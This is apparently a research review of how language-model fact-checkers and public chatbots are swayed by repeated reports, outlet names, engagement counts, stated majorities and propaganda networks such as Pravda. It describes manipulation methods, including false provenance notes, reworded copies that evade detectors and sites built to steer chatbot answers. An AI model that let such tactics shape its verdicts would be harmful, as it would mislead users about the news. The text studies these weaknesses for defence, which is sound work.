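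No judge accepted more claims under the famous names, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may itself have looked suspicious. When the three reports were worded differently, the names made no significant difference. However, three of the judges had already accepted at least 97% of those claims from invented outlets, so only Llama's acceptance rate could have risen much. These results therefore don't contradict the strong preferences for well-known outlets in other experiments.

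The note stated that all the reports were "reprints of one and the same wire story". Under Bayes' rule, a judge that accepted the note as true should have treated three copies like a single report. Llama and phi4 barely changed their answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answers too much. It had accepted 64% of the false claims on the basis of one report, but with three copies and the note it accepted none of them, and none of the true claims about invented people. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable.

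When Gemini 2.5 Pro could abstain, it answered "Unsure" for every claim with the note, which was a better answer. A developer who adds such notes should therefore also offer an "unsure" label. Otherwise, the judge may reject true stories just because several newspapers bought them from the same agency.

A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any judge. A note that lowered trust had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, but only 36% after the addition of a note that the reports were rewrites of one story. Anyone able to attach a false note could therefore discredit a well-supported report.

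Stating the reports' origin in a table, without an instruction, worked better than the note for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash but had almost no effect on phi4. The table listed each outlet and gave the same agency story number for all three reports.

### Newer models and exact instructions

The best recent models can account for dependence between reports almost perfectly if the prompt describes it exactly. In the puzzles by Shao and colleagues, the prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability within 0.001 of the correct one in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles.

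Two smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, when they should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the probability it was given at the start, so it made too little use of any report.

The researchers also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the later reports were copies. It harmed Opus and Sol whenever the later reports contained some new information, because both models followed the instruction exactly. For example, suppose two sources each provide three reports, and all six reports are independent and say "yes". Starting from even odds, the correct probability of "yes" is 98%, but counting each source once gives only 78%.

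A fact-checker will rarely know the exact dependence between news reports. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues described its strength only in words. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, although both still adjusted how they weighed the reports to the dependence in roughly the right way. The puzzles also told the models which reports shared a source, which someone would have to find out first with real news.

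### Showing the judge one report per chain

Developers can remove the copies before the reports reach the judge, so the judge does not have to follow a note. A detector processes the reports in order of publication. If a report matches an earlier one, the detector adds it to that report's chain. Otherwise, the detector starts a new chain. The judge then receives only the earliest report from each chain.

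Metales and colleagues first tested this in a simulated stream of news. Each run had 500 true claims, half of which came from a single chain of reports and the rest from two or three independent chains. It also had 171 false claims, each with an original report and ten copies. The simulation didn't run the detector on any text. It assumed that the detector would find 92% of copies, the share it had found in a separate test with agency credits removed and the articles shortened. These are the shares of claims that each judge accepted:

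| | False claims, all reports | False claims, one per chain | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies reduced acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by 0.5 to 4.2 points. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since removing copies can't help much when a judge already accepts a false claim after one report. With all the reports in the prompt, Llama accepted false claims at a higher rate than true ones, which made it worse than having no judge. False claims made up 41% of the claims it accepted, compared with 25% of all claims in the stream. Removing copies reduced the 41% to 33%.

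Many false claims still got through because a single missed copy looks like a second source. If the detector misses 8% of copies, and each miss is independent of the others, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten copies. An attacker can raise that chance by publishing more copies.

This also defeats a simple rule that accepts a claim once it has two chains of reports. Without a judge, the rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims and only 50% of the true ones, because it blocked every true story that came from one source. Accepting a claim after any three reports was worse, as it let through all the copied false claims and a quarter of the true ones.

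### Rewritten copies and colluding outlets

The detector fails when someone rewords the copies. Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 articles "in your own words", keeping every fact, name and number. Comparing five-word sequences did not link any rewrite to its original.

They therefore added a second test based on the details in each report. A program extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from both articles, then calculates:

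**novelty = details that appear only in the later report ÷ all details in the later report**

A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or figure, while a rewrite tends to reuse the original's details. If a later article has ten details and only two are new, its novelty score is 0.2. The program treated any score below 0.4 as a sign of copying.

This test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when phi4 was instructed to invent details. It was much less useful for ordinary journalism, catching 17% of pairs in which two outlets had worked from the same source. Journalists who rework an agency story or press release often add details of their own. The test also doesn't check what an article says about its details, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" would look the same.

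The researchers then ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles, into which they had inserted the claims. The first figure in each cell is the share of claims accepted with all the reports, and the second is the share with one report per chain:

| | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, copied word for word | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| False claims, rewritten | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| False claims, rewritten with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
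| False claims from two colluding outlets | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True claims | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

The reductions were larger than in the simulation, partly because a copy could now join a chain by matching any report already in it. The first row is too favourable because the researchers had found those word-for-word copies with the same detector, so it was almost certain to find them again. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but they come from only 20 original articles and one rewriting model. The judges also read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name, so the experiment is better evidence about detecting copies than about judging articles.

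Removing the copies lowered Llama's acceptance rate for true claims by 10 points and phi4's by only 2.4. Llama's rate fell more because it had relied heavily on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones. A developer therefore has to measure this drop for the model used as the judge, and may need a better judge before removing copies is worthwhile.

Colluding outlets agree on a false claim but write their own articles, so neither detector has copied text to find. Metales and colleagues propose checking who owns the outlets and when they published. Such records might also help with propaganda sites that republish one another.

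### When extra publishers made little difference

*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) found almost no effect from adding publishers. The experiment tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, as an agent that prepares short briefs on events, with details such as the date and capacity, and on resources, with an item's quantity and location. The agent received three reports of a false claim, all based on the same unsupported statement, with their origins visible. The reports came from a single publisher in one condition and from several in the other.

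The agent wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases with one publisher and in 47 of 60 with several. A difference of two cases could easily be chance. But the agent had already failed on every event brief with one publisher, so adding publishers could increase failures only on the resource briefs, where the failure rate rose from 50% to 57%.

The result is also compatible with the large effect of copies on Llama and phi4. Those tests compared one report with three, whereas Boots always used three and changed only the number of publishers. The closest comparison is a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also showed no significant difference between three identical reports from one outlet and three from different outlets. Boots never tested one report alone, so it can't show whether repetition made Qwen3-4B more likely to accept the news.

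Other simulations also suggest that one unsupported report can be enough to convince agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. Adding agents to check the conclusion may not help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% under both a majority vote and review by a judge.

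Boots did find a benefit from recording which reports depended on which. After the agents had used the false claim, all of them received a correction. When it named only the original report, 14.4% of their decisions were still wrong, compared with 8.1% when it also listed the later reports based on the original. With the fuller list, the agents corrected 36 of the 63 faulty reports, up from 16. A fact-checker that records copy chains could likewise use them to find the verdicts it should review after a newspaper retracts a story.

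### Repetition in a simulated social media feed

Repetition can also affect a model when no publisher is named. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked four small models to act as social media users. Each model saw five feeds of four posts and chose whether to share each post, comment on it or do nothing. One statement, such as "A small number of women have tetrachromatic vision, so see more colours", appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

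The researchers used 100 statements, most of them false, and varied the other posts around them. In separate runs, the models rated how important, interesting or cheerful the statements were. If repetition raised all these ratings equally, it would be making the statement more appealing in general and not specifically more believable. These are the average differences between repeated and new statements:

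| | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Gemma's truth ratings rose more than any of its other ratings, which resembles the illusory truth effect in people. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, so its response was less specific to truth. This difference matters little to a fact-checker, because repetition moved both models' truth ratings about one point closer to "definitely true". GPT-5 nano did not show this shift.

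The other posts in the feed also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, roughly as much as differences between the statements. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for only 6.4%.

The experiment compared statements that a model had seen five times with ones it had never seen, so some or all of the increase could have come from the first appearance. The models had also reacted to the repeated post in each feed, and a model that had shared it several times might have rated it higher to stay consistent. Including statements that appeared in only one feed would help separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure.

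## Likes, shares and other engagement counts

Engagement cues, such as like and share counts, measure reactions to a single post. They are easy to confuse with two other signs of public interest, the account's popularity and claims about majority opinion. Suppose an account with 400,000 followers posts that a city hospital has closed its emergency ward, and the post is shared 12,000 times. The share count is an engagement cue. The follower count measures the account's popularity, and would be the same if the post were about the weather. If the post adds that most people in the city already know about the closure, that is a claim about majority opinion, which the poster may have made up.

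A statement that most people believe something is a claim about what they think, but engagement counts are harder to interpret. People may like or share a post because they believe it, find it funny or want to mock it, and a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. *BAIT* treats appeals to a majority as a source of bias when they pressure readers to conform, as in "Millions of parents have already switched to the new formula", but not when a story reports a survey along with its limits.

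### What a count can show about truth

Whether a high count should raise or lower trust in a claim depends on whether true or false posts collect more reactions. On Twitter, false rumours seem to have been retweeted slightly more often than true ones. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) reports that 18.6% of tweets about false rumours drew a further retweet, compared with 13.7% of tweets about true ones. In a regression that controlled for other influences, the odds of a retweet were 33% higher for false rumours.

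By the raw figures, a single retweet has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74 (13.7 ÷ 18.6), which would lower the probability of the hospital claim only from 20% to 16%. Each retweet shows the post to more people and so makes further retweets more likely, which means that thousands of retweets are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. The meaning of a count also depends on the post's age, because the odds of a retweet fell about 2.7 times as fast with age for false rumours as for true ones.

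The number of reactions also depends on how many people see a post, which the platform's ranking program largely controls. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) argues that the program on X, formerly Twitter, gives misinformation extra exposure because it combines fast, impulsive reactions and slower ones into a single score, as if both were equally good evidence of quality. The paper recommends that researchers examine the mix of reactions as well as the total, but a language model judging a post can't do this if it receives only the total.

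Anyone can also buy reactions. For *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated centre for strategic communications, paid five sellers a total of €168 for fake engagement on 44 posts across six platforms. They received 6,560 likes, 3,739 shares, 15,785 views and 1,225 comments, at an average of about 0.6 cents each. More than 93% of these were still there four weeks later.

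Fake accounts are cheap too. According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), the text-message verification needed to open one cost an average of $0.08 on Facebook, $0.10 on X and Instagram, and $0.11 on TikTok. The NATO researchers traced their purchases to 6,564 accounts. Verifying that many new accounts at $0.10 each would cost about $650, so the sellers probably use the same accounts for many customers.

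A high count becomes stronger evidence against a claim if promoters of false claims buy more reactions than other people do, and almost worthless as evidence if everyone buys them. A model that was more inclined to judge a claim true because of a high count would let anyone with a few euros influence its verdicts.

### No direct test of veracity labels

No published experiment seems to have put like, share, comment or view counts into a prompt that asks a model whether a claim is true, so there are no false acceptance rates for these cues. High counts could make a model more willing to accept a claim, since people often treat popular posts as important. They could also make it more suspicious, since its training text contains many warnings that false stories spread quickly, or they could have no effect.

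Schuster and colleagues found that language models prefer newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Those numbers measure a source's audience, not the reactions to one report, so the findings do not settle whether likes and shares lead models to accept false news.

### Stated majorities

Researchers have tested more directly whether language models are swayed by being told what most people believe, though not on news. A typical test adds an invented sentence to the prompt. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the sentence begins "90% of people believe" and names one of two answers as the better one.

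In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) falsely attributed wrong answers to a majority in two kinds of task. In the first, a model picked which of two replies human raters had preferred. In the second, it answered ten-option exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The researchers tested five models, all now well behind the best. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

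The false majority reduced average accuracy by 17 to 38 percentage points on the four sets of preference tasks, but by no more than 4 points on any of the four exam subjects. This difference is partly reasonable. When the right answer is the one people prefer, a statement about what most people prefer is strong evidence, so it is sensible for a model to trust it, even though it was false here. A majority's opinion on a chemistry question is much weaker evidence. News claims are more like the exam questions, but many concern recent events that a model can't check against what it learned in training.

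Wang and colleagues also attributed wrong answers to an authority, which reduced average accuracy on the exam questions by 11 to 17 points. An authority thus seems to have misled the models about facts more than a majority did. However, the measurements were noisy enough that effects of a few points could easily be chance. Without any cue, the smaller reasoning model answered 37% of the mathematics questions correctly in the majority experiment and 57% in the authority experiment.

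The researchers conclude that reasoning gave no protection on the preference tasks, but their figures suggest it gave some. On all four sets, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer without explicit reasoning. However, GPT-4o, which also lacked explicit reasoning, lost the least of all.

### Agents that could see like counts

The closest evidence on engagement cues comes from *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, March 2026), which simulated the Chinese social network Weibo with 558 agents. A small model, Qwen-8B, controlled every agent, using a profile based on a real user. Each run started with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek and simulated one day in three-minute steps. At each step, an agent had a 1% chance of becoming active. An active agent saw a feed of posts with their current numbers of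 likes and reshares, and chose to read, like, repost or quote.

The researchers varied the size of the feed, from about 7 posts to about 33, and what the prompt said about how users typically behave. One version of the prompt described liking as the norm (about 80% likes, 15% reposts and 5% quotes), another described reposting as the norm, and a third did not mention typical behavior.

Reading made up between 73% and 98% of the agents' actions. Agents were much more likely to react to posts that already had many likes and reshares. With the smallest feed and no stated norm, the odds of a reaction were about 102 times higher for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier reactions. Agents became less likely to react as the feed grew. When the prompt described reposting as normal, larger feeds strengthened the link between a post's earlier reactions and the agents' own.

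Peng and colleagues interpret the link as strong evidence of a bandwagon effect, in which people or agents follow what others have done. But the counts came from the agents' own reactions, so a post that appealed to Qwen-8B would have collected many reactions early and many more later even if no agent could see the counts. To separate the influence of the count from the appeal of the post, the researchers would have had to show the same post with different, randomly chosen counts.

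The researchers controlled whether the prompt described liking or reposting as normal, so the effect of that statement is clearer. Without it, likes made up 4% to 10% of actions, depending on the size of the feed. When the prompt described liking as normal, they made up 15% to 25%. Reposts rose from below 0.2% to between 1.6% and 5.5% when the prompt described reposting as normal. The simulation's best evidence of social influence therefore comes from telling agents what most users do, not from showing them engagement cues, and no agent had to decide whether a post was true.

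### An early study of authority and sharing

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how social information affects both opinions and sharing. It used ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, all of which are now of historical interest only.

In the first of three experiments, the models read invented texts that contradicted common knowledge, such as one stating that water is highly toxic, and then answered related questions. ChatGPT answered more than 95% of the questions correctly without the texts. After reading them, it correctly answered 33% of questions about the false statement itself and 53% of questions only loosely related to it. All three models made more mistakes as the style of the text became more authoritative, from Twitter posts to blogs, news reports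 and research papers. However, the texts differed in more than their apparent source, and answering from the text provided might have been a reasonable reading of the task.

The second experiment measured how far a text arguing for one side of a debate changed a model's opinion. A text attributed to "your enemy" influenced ChatGPT and Vicuna less than one attributed to "your best friend". The researchers also varied the author's stated number of Twitter followers from 10 to 10 million, but this had no significant effect on the models' opinions.

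In their third experiment, Bian and colleagues had three language models rate their willingness to share tweets about public events on a scale from −2 to 2. When the researchers changed only the author's follower count, all three models were more willing to share tweets from authors with more followers. As follower counts increased, ChatGPT's willingness rose more slowly for tweets with negative emotions than for others.

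This result shows that a follower count can change a model's decision to share without detectably changing its opinion. It can't show how the models would have responded to likes, because follower counts measure popularity.

### Why sharing differs from judging truth

Someone can share a story because it is funny, useful or alarming, without having decided whether it is true. A model playing a social media user is also meant to behave as that user would, so if real users react more to popular posts, it should too. A model judging whether a claim is true should consider like and share counts only if they are evidence about the claim.

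In models, too, decisions about what to believe and what to share are partly linked. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulated social network, model-driven agents reacted more to factual news than to false news under all four moderation settings, including one without fact-checking. Researchers have found the opposite among people. *MOSAIC* suggests that the agents passed over posts they were unsure about, and that safety training made them reluctant to spread doubtful material. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a simulation run on GPT-4o mini, likewise warns that models' preference for accurate information may have inflated its agents' engagement with verified news. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that models answering surveys in the role of particular people also link belief and sharing more closely than real respondents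 do.

An experiment on sharing can mislead in both directions, because an agent may share a popular post that it would have labelled false, or ignore one because it doubts the content. These simulations also show that what a count means depends on who produced it. In a network of agents like those in *MOSAIC*, a high count would be evidence for a claim, while among the Twitter users in the rumour study it was weak evidence against it.

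### Counts that affect which posts a model reads

Like a publisher's name, an engagement count can affect which documents reach a judge even if the prompt leaves it out. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit and uses a language model to write a reply from the posts it finds. They turned 10,000 real posts into short questions, submitted each question three times, and checked whether the system found the original post, which was certain to be relevant because the question came from it.

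The system found the original post for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of questions from small ones. It was more likely to find posts that users had scored higher. In large communities, a post with 100 times the score had about 2.7 times the odds of being found. Within the discussions it used, the system also favoured comments that were already prominent.

This was an observational study, and higher-scored posts may have been clearer or easier to match with a question. Goyal and colleagues did not establish whether the search program uses the score. Most of the questions asked for advice, not for a verdict on a claim. But a fact-checker that gathered evidence this way could miss an accurate correction because few people had voted for it, even though the model writing the verdict would not be given the vote counts.

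### Mixed findings on people

Experiments on people have randomised the engagement counts that participants see, which research on language models has not done. However, two of the main experiments seem to disagree about whether showing the counts does harm.

*Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) used an online game called Fakey. Players saw a feed of current news articles, half from mainstream outlets and half from outlets that fact-checkers and other organisations had flagged as unreliable. They could share, like, fact-check or skip each article, and earned points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others. Each article displayed a single count of likes and shares combined, which the game drew at random, up to a million. Over 19 months, about 8,600 people played and saw about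 120,000 articles in total.

As the displayed engagement count rose, players liked and shared articles from unreliable outlets more often and checked them less often. The researchers grouped the articles by count, and the rank correlation between the count and the average rate was 0.97 for liking or sharing and −0.97 for checking. The correlations were weaker for mainstream articles, at 0.66 and −0.62. These correlations measure how consistently the rates rose or fell as the count increased, not how large the changes were.

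Because the engagement counts in Fakey were random, the game can show that a high count affects people differently from a low one. Every article had a count, though, so the study couldn't test whether players would have done better without them. The researchers also classified articles by outlet, so some of the "questionable" articles may have been true.

Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, added the missing comparison. They showed 628 Americans a feed of 120 posts and asked which ones they would consider sharing. Ninety of the posts were news headlines, drawn from a set in which half were true and half false. One group saw random numbers of likes and shares on every post, and the other group saw none. These are the approximate shares of headlines that participants chose to share, calculated from the study's regression:

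| | True news | False news |
|---|---|---|
| No counts | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Random counts | 7.4% | 4.8% |

The gap between true and false news grew from about 1 percentage point to about 2.5. The counts were random and so contained no information about truth, but Epstein and colleagues suggest that they made participants more attentive.

Having counts in the feed seems to have helped participants choose what to share, but higher counts still increased sharing, as they had in Fakey, and did so about equally for true and false news. Real counts are therefore partly a result of earlier counts. When the feed displayed counts, participants' choices were also harder to predict from a headline's features, such as how informative or surprising it was.

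Both studies found that higher counts lead to more sharing, but their results differ on whether the effect is stronger for bad content. Epstein and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact-checking button in the game Fakey, which reminded players to think about accuracy. Avram and colleagues accept that the game may have made players more suspicious, but see no reason this would change the effect of the counts.

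Another possible explanation is the size of the counts. In Fakey, about 69% of articles displayed a count above 100. Epstein and colleagues drew likes from a distribution in which a typical post gets only about 20 likes and one to four shares, assuming the usual natural-logarithm scale. Their experiment therefore can't show how people react to a false story that seems to have gone viral. Participants also only said what they would share.

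Neither study asked participants whether they believed the articles. The survey experiment in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* did ask. In that experiment, engagement counts also had no significant effect on willingness to share.

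## Chatbots used by the public as fact-checkers

In most experiments so far, a researcher chose the claim, the evidence and the cue. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a story is true leaves most of those choices to the chatbot. It searches the web, selects some of the pages it finds and writes a reply, usually with links. Outside researchers can't control the search results, so they test chatbots by asking about claims they know to be false and grading the replies.

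About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Only about 10% use them for news at least sometimes, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. About half of those people say they have seen information they believed to be inaccurate, and about a third struggle to tell true claims from false ones.

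### Thirty questions about foreign propaganda

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one of the fullest recent tests, which the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

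One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all the chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard asked the 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. All of them could search the web. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three sometimes show above their links.

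NPR graded each AI reply on three points:

- whether it opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point
- whether it reached the right conclusion

A reply that met all three criteria was a "debunk", and one that met none was a complete failure. NPR called replies that met one or two "muddled" and counted them as failures too. By this standard, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

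Meta AI gave a misleading reply about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video imitating the magazine. The reply didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation. The false story benefited from the magazine's name, which is the risk Khan and colleagues had warned about with impostor accounts.

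NPR compared chatbots with search engines by looking only at failures to challenge a story in any way. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

Both standards were lenient. A page of results could pass because of one link with only background information, even if few readers would click on it. A chatbot could apparently pass by adding a sound caveat to a misleading answer. The comparison therefore shows which tools most often gave readers no reason to doubt a false story, but not which left them better informed.

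NPR did not test why chatbots did better than search engines. The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as those sites appeared among the search engines' links, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages rather than from finding better ones. For example, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR of cases in which the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish and a chatbot had found and explained it, which a reader with only a list of links would have to do alone.

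This doesn't explain why AI summaries, which also process the pages, did worse than plain links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result comes from at most 14 replies.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" replies gave useful context. A more serious limitation is that the test used only false stories, so it can't measure how often these systems reject true news.

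### Timing and refusals

The chatbots did better in the NPR test than in some of NewsGuard's own audits. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies in August 2025. Newer models may explain part of the improvement, but timing could also matter. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading and that models start to cite corrections once corrections appear. Some of the stories in the NPR test were several months old.

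The 35% rate was nearly double the rate in August 2024, but over the same year the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the earlier rate was about 18% of all questions, it was about 26% of the questions that chatbots answered (18 ÷ 69). Among answered questions, then, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so much of the apparent doubling came from chatbots declining to answer less often.

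Refusals can also make a chatbot look worse at fact-checking. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. A refusal leaves the reader without a correction, but it doesn't mean the chatbot accepted the falsehood.

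### Partisan sites in answers about elections

Some websites look like independent local newspapers but exist to promote a party or candidate. Critics call them "pink slime" sites. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts reported in *Politico* magazine on how often chatbots cite them, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reproduces their main figures. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that these sites had recently covered. Of 168 replies, 81 cited at least one of the sites:

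| | Replies that cited a pink slime site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave only 24 replies, so small differences between them, such as the two-reply gap between Claude and Gemini, mean little. Only one of the 168 replies mentioned that a source was partisan.

The audit counted citations, and a partisan site can report a fact correctly, so these percentages are not false acceptance rates. They also overstate how often an ordinary voter would encounter such citations, since the analysts took their questions from the sites' own coverage. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, but that figure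 doesn't show whether unreliable sources caused the errors.

A partisan source can also slant an answer without adding a false statement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how NPR asked ChatGPT in October 2026 which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The chatbot ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. A rival with an equally good plan but no such site could have ranked lower.

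### The Pravda network

The best-known case of chatbots repeating propaganda involves Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites separate from the Soviet-era newspaper. It has about 150 domains and published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of replies repeated the claims, 48.2% debunked them and 18.2% were inconclusive. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately flooding the web to influence chatbots, a tactic known as grooming.

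In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller problem. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times from each of two countries. Only 21 of 416 replies (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Just four replies used those links to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise the NewsGuard audit for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and mixing replies that repeated a claim with replies that flagged it as disinformation. The published breakdown doesn't seem to support the last criticism, because it lists debunked claims separately. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Developers could also have fixed some failures in the weeks after NewsGuard's report. Microsoft seems to have done this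 after NPR shared its failed queries, which no longer produce an AI summary.

### Misplaced trust or a lack of other coverage

A chatbot may cite an unreliable site because it treats the site as credible, or because it finds little else on the subject, a gap in coverage that researchers call a data void. If trust were the main cause, chatbots should cite the site even when better reports are easy to find. If data voids were the main cause, the citations should appear mostly in answers about obscure subjects.

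Alyukov and colleagues' results fit the second prediction:

| Type of question | Replies | Replies that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five claims with details specific to Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

No chatbot linked to Pravda when mainstream coverage was plentiful, which is the clearest evidence against a general preference for the network. But almost all the links that did appear came from Copilot, and the obscure questions closely matched the wording of Pravda stories, so a search program would have ranked those stories highly even if other coverage had existed.

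The language of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. When NewsGuard asked chatbots questions in Mandarin and English, the Chinese sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik appeared nine times in the Mandarin replies. No English reply cited any Sputnik site, although Sputnik also publishes in English. This suggests that the pages available in each language mattered more than trust in Sputnik, which should have led the chatbots to cite it in both languages.

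A lack of coverage can't be the whole explanation. The Ballot Brief is a website about American elections that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, reports *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used better sources, established voter guides run by nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude treated the site as more reliable, because a site written to match voters' questions may rank higher in search results.

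Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 well-covered claims taken from fact-checkers' articles. Overall, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the cited sources that had a credibility rating were rated low. But when asked about the war in Ukraine, the assistants still cited disinformation sites about 130 times, and roughly three-quarters of those citations were tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda.

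The same study offers some evidence that careful selection of sources helps. Low-credibility sites made up 0.4% of GPT-5's rated sources when it used its slower "thinking" mode and 2.2% when it did not. Both modes drew on the same web, so coverage alone would not explain the difference. However, judging from the overall averages, the thinking mode produced only about a tenth of the results, and those replies may have concerned easier claims.

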